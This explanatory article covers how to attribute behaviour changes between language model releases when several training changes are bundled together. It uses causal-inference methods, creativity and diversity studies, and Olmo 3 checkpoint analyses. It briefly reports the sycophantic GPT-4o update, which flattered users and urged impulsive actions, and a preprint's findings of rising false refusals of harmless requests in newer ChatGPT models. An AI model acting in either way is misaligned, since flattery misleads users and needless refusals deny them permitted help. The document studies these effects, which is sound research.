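# Attributing behavior changes between model releases when training changes come bundled together

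## What does it mean to say that one training change caused a difference?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers often replace their models, and each new model tends to behave a little differently from the last. It may refuse more requests, flatter the user less, or write duller stories. Attribution means working out which of the developer's changes caused such a difference.

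Developers usually change several things at once, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a difference. These *bundled changes* reach the public as one release. Anyone can then make a *release comparison* by testing the old and new models as published, but without control over what differs between them. Much can differ, because a model goes through many steps before it reaches users.

### How developers train a model

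Most companies publish little about their training. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, is an exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints for a whole family of models. (A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.)

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the text in a huge corpus. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, which are words or word fragments. It was then trained on 100 billion tokens selected to improve its mathematics, code and question answering, and on another 100 billion selected to get it used to long documents. All this took about 47 days and produced a *base model*, which continues a text plausibly but has had little training in answering people.

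Everything after that is *post-training*, which took about nine days for the same model. It commonly begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate example responses. *Preference optimization* trains the model on judgments of which of two responses is better. One method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. *Reasoning training* teaches the model to work through a problem in text before it answers. The model can learn this by imitating such text or by reinforcement learning, which reinforces its successful attempts at problems with checkable answers. *Safety fine-tuning* uses examples or rewards meant to reduce harmful responses.

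Training stages overlap more than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put written-out reasoning into Olmo 3's data before post-training began, and more of it into the SFT examples, so the model has no single reasoning-training stage. Safety training can be just as hard to isolate. OpenAI runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

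The order of training stages also varies. Among the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before DPO and a final alignment stage after DPO. Developers can also train several versions from one base model. Ettinger and colleagues made a "Think" version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length, an "Instruct" version that answers directly, and an "RL-Zero" version that skipped SFT.

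### The deployment layer

Users interact with a model's weights through a *deployment layer*. This layer includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before the conversation) and the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. Many products also have a setting for how long the model reasons, filters that screen requests, and routing, which sends some requests to a different model. Changing any of these can alter behavior even if the weights stay the same.

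In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, complained that its models had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes Anthropic made to the product. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26 it introduced a bug that, once a session had sat idle for over an hour, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning for the rest of that session. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. The changes reached different users at different times, and together they looked like one broad decline.

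The word limit was released alongside a new model, Opus 4.7. Anyone who compared Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with Opus 4.6 from a week earlier was therefore comparing different prompts as well as different models. Anthropic later separated the two effects by deleting lines of the prompt one at a time and retesting. On one evaluation, it found that the word limit caused a 3% drop for both models.

Filters and routing can matter more, at least on some subjects. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the answer. Over 95% of early sessions never switched models, but a tester with a list of biology questions would have been grading Opus much of the time. The filters also change. *Improving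 Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules within months of launch.

The later pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so comparing them isolates the effect of the safeguards unusually well. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks. The 0.7-point difference is due to the safeguards or to chance. The previous release, Fable 5.1, scored 52.6%, and anything Anthropic changed between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 could have contributed to the 22-point gap. Running both versions at the same effort level would not make them comparable, because the amount of thinking at a given level can differ between models, according to Anthropic's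 *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*.

### A bundle that went wrong

Attribution can be hard even for the people who did the training, as OpenAI found in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update had combined better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other changes. One change was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

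Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. This explanation is plausible and comes from people with full access, but they made the diagnosis after the fact, and OpenAI published no scores for versions of the model that left out one of the changes.

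Outsiders have much less information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has more than 190 pages, nearly all of them about testing. Its description of post-training includes little beyond the word "rigorous" and the aim of matching the company's published values. Anthropic mentions that it keeps snapshots from various points in training and has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Attribution needs these materials, but the published results come from the final model unless the company notes otherwise.

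### The missing model

The causal effect of a training change is the difference between the model that developers trained and the same model trained without the change. Statisticians call the two results *potential outcomes*. *Causal inference from $2^k$ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (Dasgupta, Pillai and Rubin, 2012) starts from this definition and the problem that nobody observes more than one potential outcome for the same unit. For example, if a patient takes a drug, nobody observes what would have happened to that patient without it.

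Unlike doctors, model developers can copy a checkpoint, train one copy with the change and the other without it, and test both. The copies will also differ slightly by chance, because every run depends on a *seed*, the number that fixes its random choices. A careful experimenter therefore repeats each run with several seeds. The main obstacle is computing time. For a model like the larger Olmo 3, each extra version could take about nine more days of post-training on a large cluster.

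The definition requires "the change" to be one definite thing, so Dasgupta and colleagues assume that a treatment has no hidden versions. Safety fine-tuning has many versions, such as training on a thousand examples of polite refusals or adding a penalty during reinforcement learning, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same effect on a short story. "Without the change" also has to be defined. A developer who drops the safety examples can train on fewer examples or replace them with ordinary ones, and the two resulting models may behave differently.

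### Three meanings of "the effect"

In an invented example, a company's old release scores 60 on a test of creative writing. Its new release adds reasoning training and safety fine-tuning to the old recipe, changes nothing else, and scores 45. We assume both scores are exact. Since each change can be included or left out, there are four possible recipes, and the company has trained two of them.

| | Without safety fine-tuning | With safety fine-tuning |
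|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning training** | 60 (old release) | no such model |
| **With reasoning training** | no such model | 45 (new release) |

Let $Y_{rs}$ be the score, where $r$ is 1 if the recipe includes reasoning training and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is defined the same way for safety fine-tuning. Then $Y_{00} = 60$ and $Y_{11} = 45$, while $Y_{10}$ and $Y_{01}$ are unknown.

Now, what is the effect of safety fine-tuning on this score? It could be the effect of adding it to the old recipe, $Y_{01} - Y_{00}$. It could be the difference it makes within the new recipe, $Y_{11} - Y_{10}$, which a developer would find by taking it out again. Or it could be the average of those two differences:

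$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{01} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{11} - Y_{10})\right]$$

This average is called the *main effect*. *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (Pashley and Bind, 2021) defines it for any number of treatments by averaging each treatment's effect over all settings of the others.

People who ask about "the effect" may want any of these. A company that wonders whether dropping safety fine-tuning would bring back the better stories needs the difference within the new recipe. A rival that has no reasoning model and is considering adding safety fine-tuning needs the difference within the old recipe. The main effect suits a researcher looking for a general tendency, but it can mislead the company and the rival, because it can be zero when there is a gain in one recipe and an equal loss in the other. All three numbers are the same if the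 two changes do not *interact*, that is, if the effect of one does not depend on the presence of the other. Each of the three formulas includes a score that the company does not have.

### Why 15 points cannot be divided up

The only observed difference is the drop of 15 points. In terms of separate effects it breaks down like this:

$$-15 = (Y_{10} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{01} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00})$$

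The first bracket is the effect of adding reasoning training to the old recipe, the second is the effect of adding safety fine-tuning to the old recipe, and the third is their interaction. Both unknown scores cancel on the right-hand side, leaving $Y_{11} - Y_{00}$, so the equation holds whatever those scores are. The two observed scores are therefore consistent with reasoning training having caused the whole drop. They are also consistent with reasoning training having improved the writing and safety fine-tuning having then lowered the improved model's score by more than 15 points.

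The number of effects to separate more than doubles with each added change. With $k$ changes, each either present or absent, there are $2^k$ possible recipes. Dasgupta and colleagues show that comparisons among them yield $2^k - 1$ separate effects, one for each change and one for each combination of changes. Two changes give three effects. If the new release also had new preference data, there would be seven: three single effects, three pairs and one interaction of all three. Ten changes give 1,023. Comparing two releases gives only one number, however many changes were made. OpenAI named three changes in its GPT-4o update and said there were others, so the one visible shift toward flattery combined at least seven effects.

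Assuming that the changes simply add up removes the interactions, but the creativity example still has two unknowns and one equation. Pashley and Bind describe a similar problem in health research. They wanted to estimate the effects of four pesticides on body mass index from survey data, where some combinations of exposures may have few people or none. A standard regression still produces estimates because it fills in the missing outcomes by assumption, and the analyst may not notice. Someone who attributes the whole 15-point drop to safety fine-tuning is likewise assuming that a model with reasoning training alone would have scored 60. Waiting for the next release seldom helps, since it adds only one more score and usually more changes.

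Scores from unreleased models help separate the effects of bundled changes. Checkpoints from between the training stages can supply such scores, if the developer kept them. In an *ablation*, an experimenter removes or adds one component and keeps the rest of the recipe fixed, which fills one blank in the table. A *factorial experiment* fills all the blanks, or a chosen subset, and can therefore measure interactions. Researchers can also train the same stages in a different order to find out whether an effect depends on what came before it. They use *mediation analysis* to look for the route by which a change acts, for instance whether safety fine-tuning lowers the creativity score by making the stories shorter. Researchers can apply all of these methods to mathematics or coding scores to test for an *alignment tax*, a loss of capability or some other cost that comes from making a model aligned.

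## What do creativity scores show across successive releases?

Much of the evidence on whether newer models are less creative comes from comparing releases, and the results are mixed. By one measure, different companies' models give more similar answers than they did in 2023, but newer models score higher on some creativity tests and lower on others. The results conflict partly because the tests measure different things under the name "creativity".

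### What the tests measure

Two of the most common creativity tests were designed by psychologists for use on people. In the *Alternate Uses Task* (AUT), the test-taker lists unconventional uses for an everyday object, such as a shoe. Scorers can count the ideas, count the categories they fall into, or rate how unusual they are. In the *Divergent Association Task* (DAT), the test-taker names ten nouns that differ as much as possible in meaning, and a program computes the average distance between all pairs. Both tests target divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied ideas, which is only part of creativity. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which divergent thinking had an average correlation of only 0.27 with creativity-related measures.

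Programs measure distance in meaning with *embeddings*. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The *cosine distance* between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \cos(u,v)$$

This is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, use it to define two quantities. Suppose models $a$ and $b$ each answer the same prompt $N$ times, and $v_{a,i}$ is the vector for model $a$'s $i$-th answer. The average distance between two answers from model $a$ is its output diversity on that prompt:

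$$D_a = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(v_{a,i}, v_{a,j})$$

The average distance between an answer from $a$ and an answer from $b$ shows how much the two models differ:

$$D_{ab} = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} d(v_{a,i}, v_{b,j})$$

Neither number depends on whether the answers are any good. For that, researchers ask people or another language model to rate answers or to choose the better of two. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, therefore score quality, novelty and diversity separately. With similarity between models added, there are four properties to keep apart:

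| Property | What it describes | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Originality, or novelty | How far an answer departs from the usual ones | Ratings of AUT ideas |
| Quality | How well an answer does its job | Experts' choices between two answers |
| Output diversity | How much one model's answers to a prompt differ | $D_a$ |
| Similarity between models | How close different models' answers are | $D_{ab}$ (lower means more similar) |

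A model that told the same brilliant story every time would have high originality and quality but no output diversity. The DAT measures the spread of ten words within one list, which is easy to mistake for output diversity. A model could produce the same list on every attempt and still score well.

### Are different companies' models converging?

The longest comparison so far, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model did the AUT for ten objects and answered the 100 prompts of Infinity-Chat100, a set of open-ended requests from real users compiled in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). Each model answered each prompt once, with the same requested sampling settings.

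Patel and colleagues put the 27 months in which these models came out in order and grouped them into nine bins of three. Within each bin, they paired models from different providers and computed the cosine distance between their answers to the same prompt. They averaged this over prompts to get one distance $\bar d_{ij}$ for each pair of models $i$ and $j$, then fitted a straight line:

$$\bar d_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\, b_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

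Here $b_{ij}$ is the bin number, from 1 to 9, and $\beta$ is the average change in distance from one bin to the next. Some providers release far more models than others, so the researchers repeated the fit 1,000 times, each time drawing one model per provider in each bin.

All 1,000 slopes were negative on both tests. On the AUT, the median slope was −0.01385 per bin, and the average distance fell by more than a fifth, from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Infinity-Chat100, the slope was only −0.00167, and the distance fell by roughly 4%, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, with most of the visible decline from 2025 onward. The per-bin slopes are not yearly rates, because companies released models less often in 2023, so the early bins cover more time.

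Patel and colleagues describe the trend as an association, with release date standing in for everything that changed between generations, including training data, architecture and post-training. They also write that the result suggests models are becoming less creative at open-ended tasks. This does not follow from the distances, because the analysis includes no scores for the originality or quality of answers. If every model in 2023 had offered a different dull use for a shoe, and every model in 2026 had offered the same ingenious one, the distance would have fallen while originality rose. Convergence could still be a loss for users as a group, since someone who asks three companies' models for ideas would get fewer distinct ones.

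It is also unclear that the models moved toward one another. If all vectors have length 1, the expected distance between a random answer from model $a$ and a random answer from model $b$ splits into two parts:

$$E[d_{ab}] = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_a + D_b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_a - \mu_b \rVert^2$$

In this formula, $D_a$ and $D_b$ are the expected distances between two answers from the same model, and $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the models' average answer vectors. The total can fall because the averages move closer together, or because each model's own answers become more similar while the averages stay the same. Distinguishing these two explanations requires several answers per prompt from each model, but Patel and colleagues collected only one.

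Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30. Across 18 current models, the embedding distance averaged 0.101 between two answers from the same model and 0.176 between answers from different models. By the formula above, the spread within models accounts for more than half of the distance between models.

Qiu and colleagues also followed 15 open-weight models from five families, with one release per family per year from 2024 to 2026. The distance between models, measured with embeddings of whole answers, fell by 10%, consistent with Patel and colleagues' result. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, using the same embedding model, the distance rose by 9.6%. To decide which measure to trust, they asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.606 with sentence-level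 matching and at 0.417 with whole-answer embeddings. Whole-answer embeddings seem to reflect a shared theme more readily than shared content. For example, one pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

The better-supported trend across these 15 models is that outputs from the same model have become more alike. Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures of the distance between outputs, covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Distances within a model changed significantly on 22 measures and fell on 17. Distances between models changed significantly on 21 and rose on 14.

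Embedding scores also need a sensible baseline. Jiang and colleagues had reported that one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out that any two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs that expressed different ideas also exceeded 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

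This criticism weakens claims about how far apart the answers are more than claims about how that distance changes across releases. Answers in every release bin shared a prompt, so the shared prompt alone cannot explain why distances fell, but a change in the form of the answers might. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of AUT uses as a single text, and the embedding of a long list may mostly reflect its general topic, such as "things to do with a shoe". If newer models write longer lists, their answers could look more alike without containing more similar ideas. The researchers include limits on response length among the checks still to be done.

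### Do newer models score lower?

In early 2025, Haase and colleagues tested whether models had become more original by giving 14 of them the DAT and the AUT and comparing the results with published scores from 2023. On the DAT, GPT-4o averaged the 43rd percentile of human test-takers, whereas GPT-4 had scored at the 83rd in an earlier study. On the AUT, average originality was 3.67, compared with 3.22 for GPT-4 in March 2023, a rise that could be due to chance. They concluded that models had not become more creative in about two years and that GPT-4 had got worse.

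The 40-point drop on the DAT is the difference between GPT-4's score in one team's study and GPT-4o's score in another's. Differences in testing can change a model's score even when its weights stay the same. Haase and colleagues tried a second DAT prompt that was identical except that it did not name the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 49th percentile with that prompt and at the 78th when the prompt named the test. For GPT-4o the difference was only about six points, so this change of wording would not explain its drop, but other differences between the two studies might.

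The choice of test matters just as much. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, ranked second to last on the DAT but second on the AUT. Someone could use the DAT result to argue that reasoning training harms creativity, or the AUT result to argue that it helps.

Hou and colleagues gave 17 models eight tasks in divergent thinking, creative writing, and mathematics and coding, and found that newer models scored higher on quality, novelty and diversity. Part of that improvement reflects skills few people would call creativity, because the quality score includes whether code runs and whether mathematical solutions are correct. The largest models had little advantage in divergent thinking, where Mistral-7B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 0.679 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.697.

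Hou and colleagues also found that a high score on one kind of novelty was a poor guide to scores on the others. Models that wrote stories with surprising turns tended, if anything, to do worse at finding unusual solutions to coding problems, with a correlation of −0.25 between the two scores. Novelty is relative to a reference point, and the two scores used different ones. The story score measured jumps in meaning between neighboring sentences, while the coding score measured departures from known human solutions. An average over such measures depends heavily on which ones the researchers included.

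Bhat and colleagues showed 678 advertising and marketing professionals pairs of anonymous campaign ideas from 16 models and collected 11,012 choices. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, came last, but according to the fitted ranking, the top model would beat it in only about 61% of comparisons. They measured output diversity separately, using ten answers per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet varied their answers most, while Grok 3 Beta and two Llama models tended to repeat themselves.

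They found no systematic relationship between reasoning tuning and output diversity. Some reasoning models varied their answers a lot and others did not. This is evidence against the idea that a reasoning model is bound to be repetitive. It is weak evidence that reasoning training has no effect, since the 16 models came from eight companies with eight sets of data and methods. A moderate loss from reasoning training could easily disappear among those differences. (Controlled experiments on this question come later.)

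### An alignment tax read off a release comparison

The preprint *When Better Means Less* (2026) goes further than these studies by naming a cause. OpenAI was about to retire chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026 and direct users to gpt-5.1-chat and gpt-5.2-chat. The preprint compares 2,310 responses from the three models to 41 questions, nine longer conversations and 60 prompts designed to reveal false refusals (refusals of harmless requests).

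The share of responses with full original content fell from 34.3% to 5.1%. False refusals rose from 4.0% to 17.7% by automatic scoring, and from 15.2% to 42.8% when five language models judged the responses by a stricter standard. Scores on standard benchmark questions did not differ significantly, and the newer models were better at staying engaged and keeping track of context in long conversations.

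*When Better Means Less* treats these changes as an alignment tax, which it defines as what a model loses when it is optimized for alignment. The loss here is a 29-point fall in original content compared with an earlier OpenAI model, but that comparison cannot show that alignment caused the fall. The study kept the questions and means of access the same, but it did not control training, and none of the three models is a version of another without the safety fine-tuning. With 2,310 responses, the differences between the models are very unlikely to be due to chance alone. The number of responses does not help identify the cause, because they all come from three training recipes.

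Other explanations fit the same numbers. OpenAI might have trained the newer models to answer more briefly, or to ask what the user wants before writing a whole story. Either could lower the share of full original content without any safety training. The preprint proposes that the newer models react to alarming keywords rather than to what a request means, which causes both the refusals and the loss of creativity. This hypothesis is reasonable, but more plausible for the refusals, since safety fine-tuning directly targets what a model refuses. Testing it would require a version of gpt-5.1-chat without the safety fine-tuning, or at least checking whether the creative losses occur mainly in requests containing such keywords.

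The definition is also too broad. It counts lost ability, changes of style and the gains in long conversations as parts of the tax, so almost any difference between two releases would confirm that a tax exists.

### What else differs between releases

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) had models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* headlines. They found less variety of grammar, and especially of vocabulary types, in newer models than in those from 2023. They suggest that instruction tuning, which is training to follow instructions, narrows a model's range. But the comparison has several *confounders*, which are differences that accompany the change of interest and also affect the score. The older models were base models, whereas the newer ones were instruction-tuned and had a prompt telling them to act as a professional journalist and write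 a paragraph of two or three sentences. Generation and size changed along with tuning and prompt. The newspaper's own paragraphs hardly changed over the period, so a general shift in news writing does not explain the result.

**Data and distillation.** Newer models have usually been trained on more recent text, which Hou and colleagues warn can help them on tests that reward departures from existing writing. The training data may also have included the tests themselves. Haase and colleagues suspect this happened with the AUT, on which nearly all the models they tested did well. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could make different companies' models sound alike even if neither company changed its safety training. Patel and colleagues say their regression cannot account for distillation.

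Hou and colleagues found that the overall score rose with model size within a single generation, Qwen 2.5, from 0.406 at 7 billion weights to 0.549 at 72 billion. A company that replaces a large model with a smaller, cheaper one could therefore get a lower score without changing its training method.

Researchers usually request the same temperature, the main setting for randomness, from every model, but the request may have no effect. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree", then repeated the test at temperature 0, which should nearly eliminate variation. For 47 of the models, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5, the answers varied as much as before. Parikh also found that 22 of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off gave more conventional answers at their default setting than with reasoning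 off. A company that turns reasoning on by default may therefore make a model look less original, even if it did not train the model to be less original.

Testers may be unable to see the system prompt or the routing behind an answer. Refusals and routing kept several organizations from fully evaluating Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI.

Longer responses leave more room for ideas and change embedding distances, so length can affect creativity scores. Among the models that Qiu and colleagues followed, differences in length between models grew by 31.5% from 2024 to 2026. Bhat and colleagues largely avoided this problem by asking for ideas of under 50 words. But training can also affect creativity by changing response length, in which case length is a mediator and holding it fixed would hide part of the effect.

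Bhat and colleagues had three language models judge the same pairs of campaign ideas as the professionals. The rank correlation between the models' judgments and the professionals' ranged from 0.04 to 0.63, depending on the judge, the task and the judge's instructions. The model judges often placed OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the professionals put it near the middle. If newer models write in a style that a model judge favors, their scores will rise even if people don't like the results better.

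### What more releases can and cannot repair

Testing the old and new models together, with the same prompts and the same scorer, is a simple remedy for some of these problems. Patel and colleagues did this, but Haase and colleagues relied on scores from 2023. This approach only works while the old model is still available. Companies could also alter a model while keeping its name, so Parikh tested 41 models twice, about three months apart. The models' collective answers changed hardly more than they would through random sampling.

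Adding more releases also reduces the influence of any one odd model. It does not separate causes that change together. Suppose a release's score $y$ depends on several properties $x_1, \dots, x_m$, such as its size, the amount of reasoning training and the share of its data written by other models:

$$y = a + \gamma_1 x_1 + \dots + \gamma_m x_m + \varepsilon$$

If a researcher regresses the score on release date alone, the slope will be, apart from chance,

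$$\beta = \gamma_1 \delta_1 + \dots + \gamma_m \delta_m$$

where $\delta_j$ is how fast property $x_j$ rises with release date. The slope therefore mixes the effect of each property with how quickly that property spread. It can be negative because of a property that nobody measured. It can also be zero when two large effects cancel. A thousand more releases would give a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

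Researchers could add the properties to the regression, but companies disclose few of them. Even with full disclosure, the regression could not separate the effects of two properties that always increased together. Parikh notes that size, recency and intensity of post-training vary together among the 105 models in the census.

Comparing models within one family controls for whatever stays constant at a company, such as house style, but not for whatever the company changed. Parikh scored each model by *surprisal*, a measure of how improbable its answers are given everyone else's. Within the families of six major providers, surprisal tended to fall with each release, with a correlation of −0.27. But families mix small models and flagships. When Parikh compared models only within the same size class, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily produce, so the scores don't support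 a general rule that newer models are more conventional. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models still became more conventional, while Claude's fifth generation became less so.

The most informative pairs share a base model. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 have the same base, but V3.2's answers had a surprisal of 3.23 bits, compared with 1.61 for V3-0324, so they were on average about a third as probable. At temperature 0 the gap shrank to roughly half a bit, so most of it came from V3.2 sampling more widely and less from a change in its most likely answers. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 also shares its base with V3. Hou and colleagues ran each model once, and R1 scored lower than V3 on quality (0.677 against 0.749) and novelty (0.575 against 0.616), and slightly higher on diversity (0.742 against 0.728).

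A shared base rules out the original pretraining as the cause of such differences, but the later training still combines several changes. V3.2 went through both further training on text and a new reinforcement learning recipe, and which of them made its answers more varied cannot be determined from its final scores.

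## What do checkpoints from between training stages show?

A checkpoint of V3.2 from just before its reinforcement learning would have shown how varied the model's answers already were at that point. A few developers do publish a checkpoint after every stage of post-training, which divides one large difference between two models into several smaller steps. Let $Y_0$ be the base model's score on some test and $Y_k$ the score after stage $k$. With $K$ stages, the total change is

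$$Y_K - Y_0 = (Y_1 - Y_0) + (Y_2 - Y_1) + \dots + (Y_K - Y_{K-1})$$

The intermediate scores cancel, so the steps add up to the total however strongly the stages interact. Each step is the effect of one stage on the model that the earlier stages produced, and the same stage might have a different effect on a different model.

Take the invented company whose creative writing score fell from 60 to 45. Suppose it had added reasoning training to the old model first and safety fine-tuning afterwards, and that the checkpoint in between scored 50. That score fills in $Y_{10}$, one of the two blanks in the table of recipes. Reasoning training cost 10 points, and safety fine-tuning cost another 5 in a model that already had reasoning training. But $Y_{01}$ is still blank, so nobody knows what safety fine-tuning would have done to the old model, or whether the two changes interact. (Experiments that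 vary the order of the stages, which come later, address this.)

### The Olmo 3 family tree

This kind of analysis requires checkpoints from earlier in training as well as a model's final weights. *Represented but misread* could follow changes stage by stage in the OLMo and Apertus models, but had only a base and a final version of Google's Gemma 3. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B has no published base model.

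The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion weights, is especially useful because its post-training has several branches. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, describe them as follows:

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | About 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | About 200,000 preference pairs | About 105,000 prompts |
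| Instruct | About 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from several sources, including three GPT models | About 260,000 preference pairs, some from longer conversations | Same method as Think |
| RL-Zero | None | None | Starts directly from the base model, with separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general requests |

The table doesn't show that Instruct's SFT started from the checkpoint produced by Think's SFT rather than from the base model. Every Instruct model has therefore already learned from 2.3 million examples of written-out reasoning. Olmo 3 has no checkpoint that went through ordinary SFT without reasoning SFT first, so Think can't be compared cleanly with a version that had no reasoning training.

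Each published checkpoint also comes from a single run. For the 32-billion-weight model, Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates and other settings, and presumably published the runs that worked best. Outsiders who test the checkpoints can measure how much scores vary between prompts, but not how much a stage's effect would vary if someone repeated it with a new seed.

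### Where the variety went

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints: the base model, three from Think, three from Instruct and six RL-Zero models. The 15 tasks included summarizing, coding, mathematics, following instructions, writing stories and answering questions on which people's values differ. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times with the same sampling settings. The researchers deleted any reasoning text before scoring, so the results cover only final answers.

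Their main measure was output diversity, again calculated as an average embedding distance. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Instruct's −38 compares its SFT checkpoint with the base model. But Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity left, and ended at 62%, a gain of 24 points. DPO then removed nearly all of that gain. Neither Think's 62-point drop nor Instruct's 24-point gain is "the effect of SFT", because Think's SFT started from the base model, while Instruct's used different data and started from a model that had already narrowed.

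The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct branch, DPO lowered diversity by 63 points on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what a program will output, but by only 2 on WildBench, a set of real users' requests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised diversity by 21 points and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the branches mainly to the SFT data. Think learned from two teachers (models whose outputs serve as training examples), while Instruct learned from a wider mix, and a model that imitates two similar teachers may learn a narrow range of answers. The researchers recommend using more teachers when variety matters. Their hypothesis is sensible, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of teachers because the branches differ in at least three other ways: whether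 the examples contain reasoning, whether they teach the model to call software tools, and which checkpoint SFT started from. The researchers leave direct tests of the data mix to future work.

In their own results, Think's SFT checkpoint lost more diversity than Instruct's on 13 of the 15 tasks, though they write that it did so on all 15. The exceptions were WildBench and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions such as word limits, where Instruct's SFT checkpoint was less varied than Think's.

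DPO removed 4 points from Think and 23 from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little variety left to lose. If so, the 4-point drop is weak evidence of how DPO would affect a model that had not been through Think's SFT. But the preference pairs also differed. Ettinger and colleagues chose Instruct's pairs partly to encourage concise answers, and that alone could have made the answers more alike.

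RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable answers preserves variety, because training that barely changes a model's answers will also leave their variety intact. Most of these models had changed little in other ways too, solving between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

One RL-Zero model trained for longer on code solved about two-thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, which is far more than the base model solved. Its outputs were slightly more diverse overall than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), but its correct programs were less diverse (0.071 against 0.123).

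### Better stories, but fewer kinds

For creative writing, Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 500 story prompts from the WritingPrompts collection. They used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to compare each model's stories with the base model's.

| Checkpoint | Output diversity | Preferred to the base model's story |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | – |
| Think, after SFT | 0.240 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.205 | 98.0% |
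| Think, final | 0.199 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.276 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.225 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 0.202 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero (six models) | 0.523–0.546 | 49–55% |

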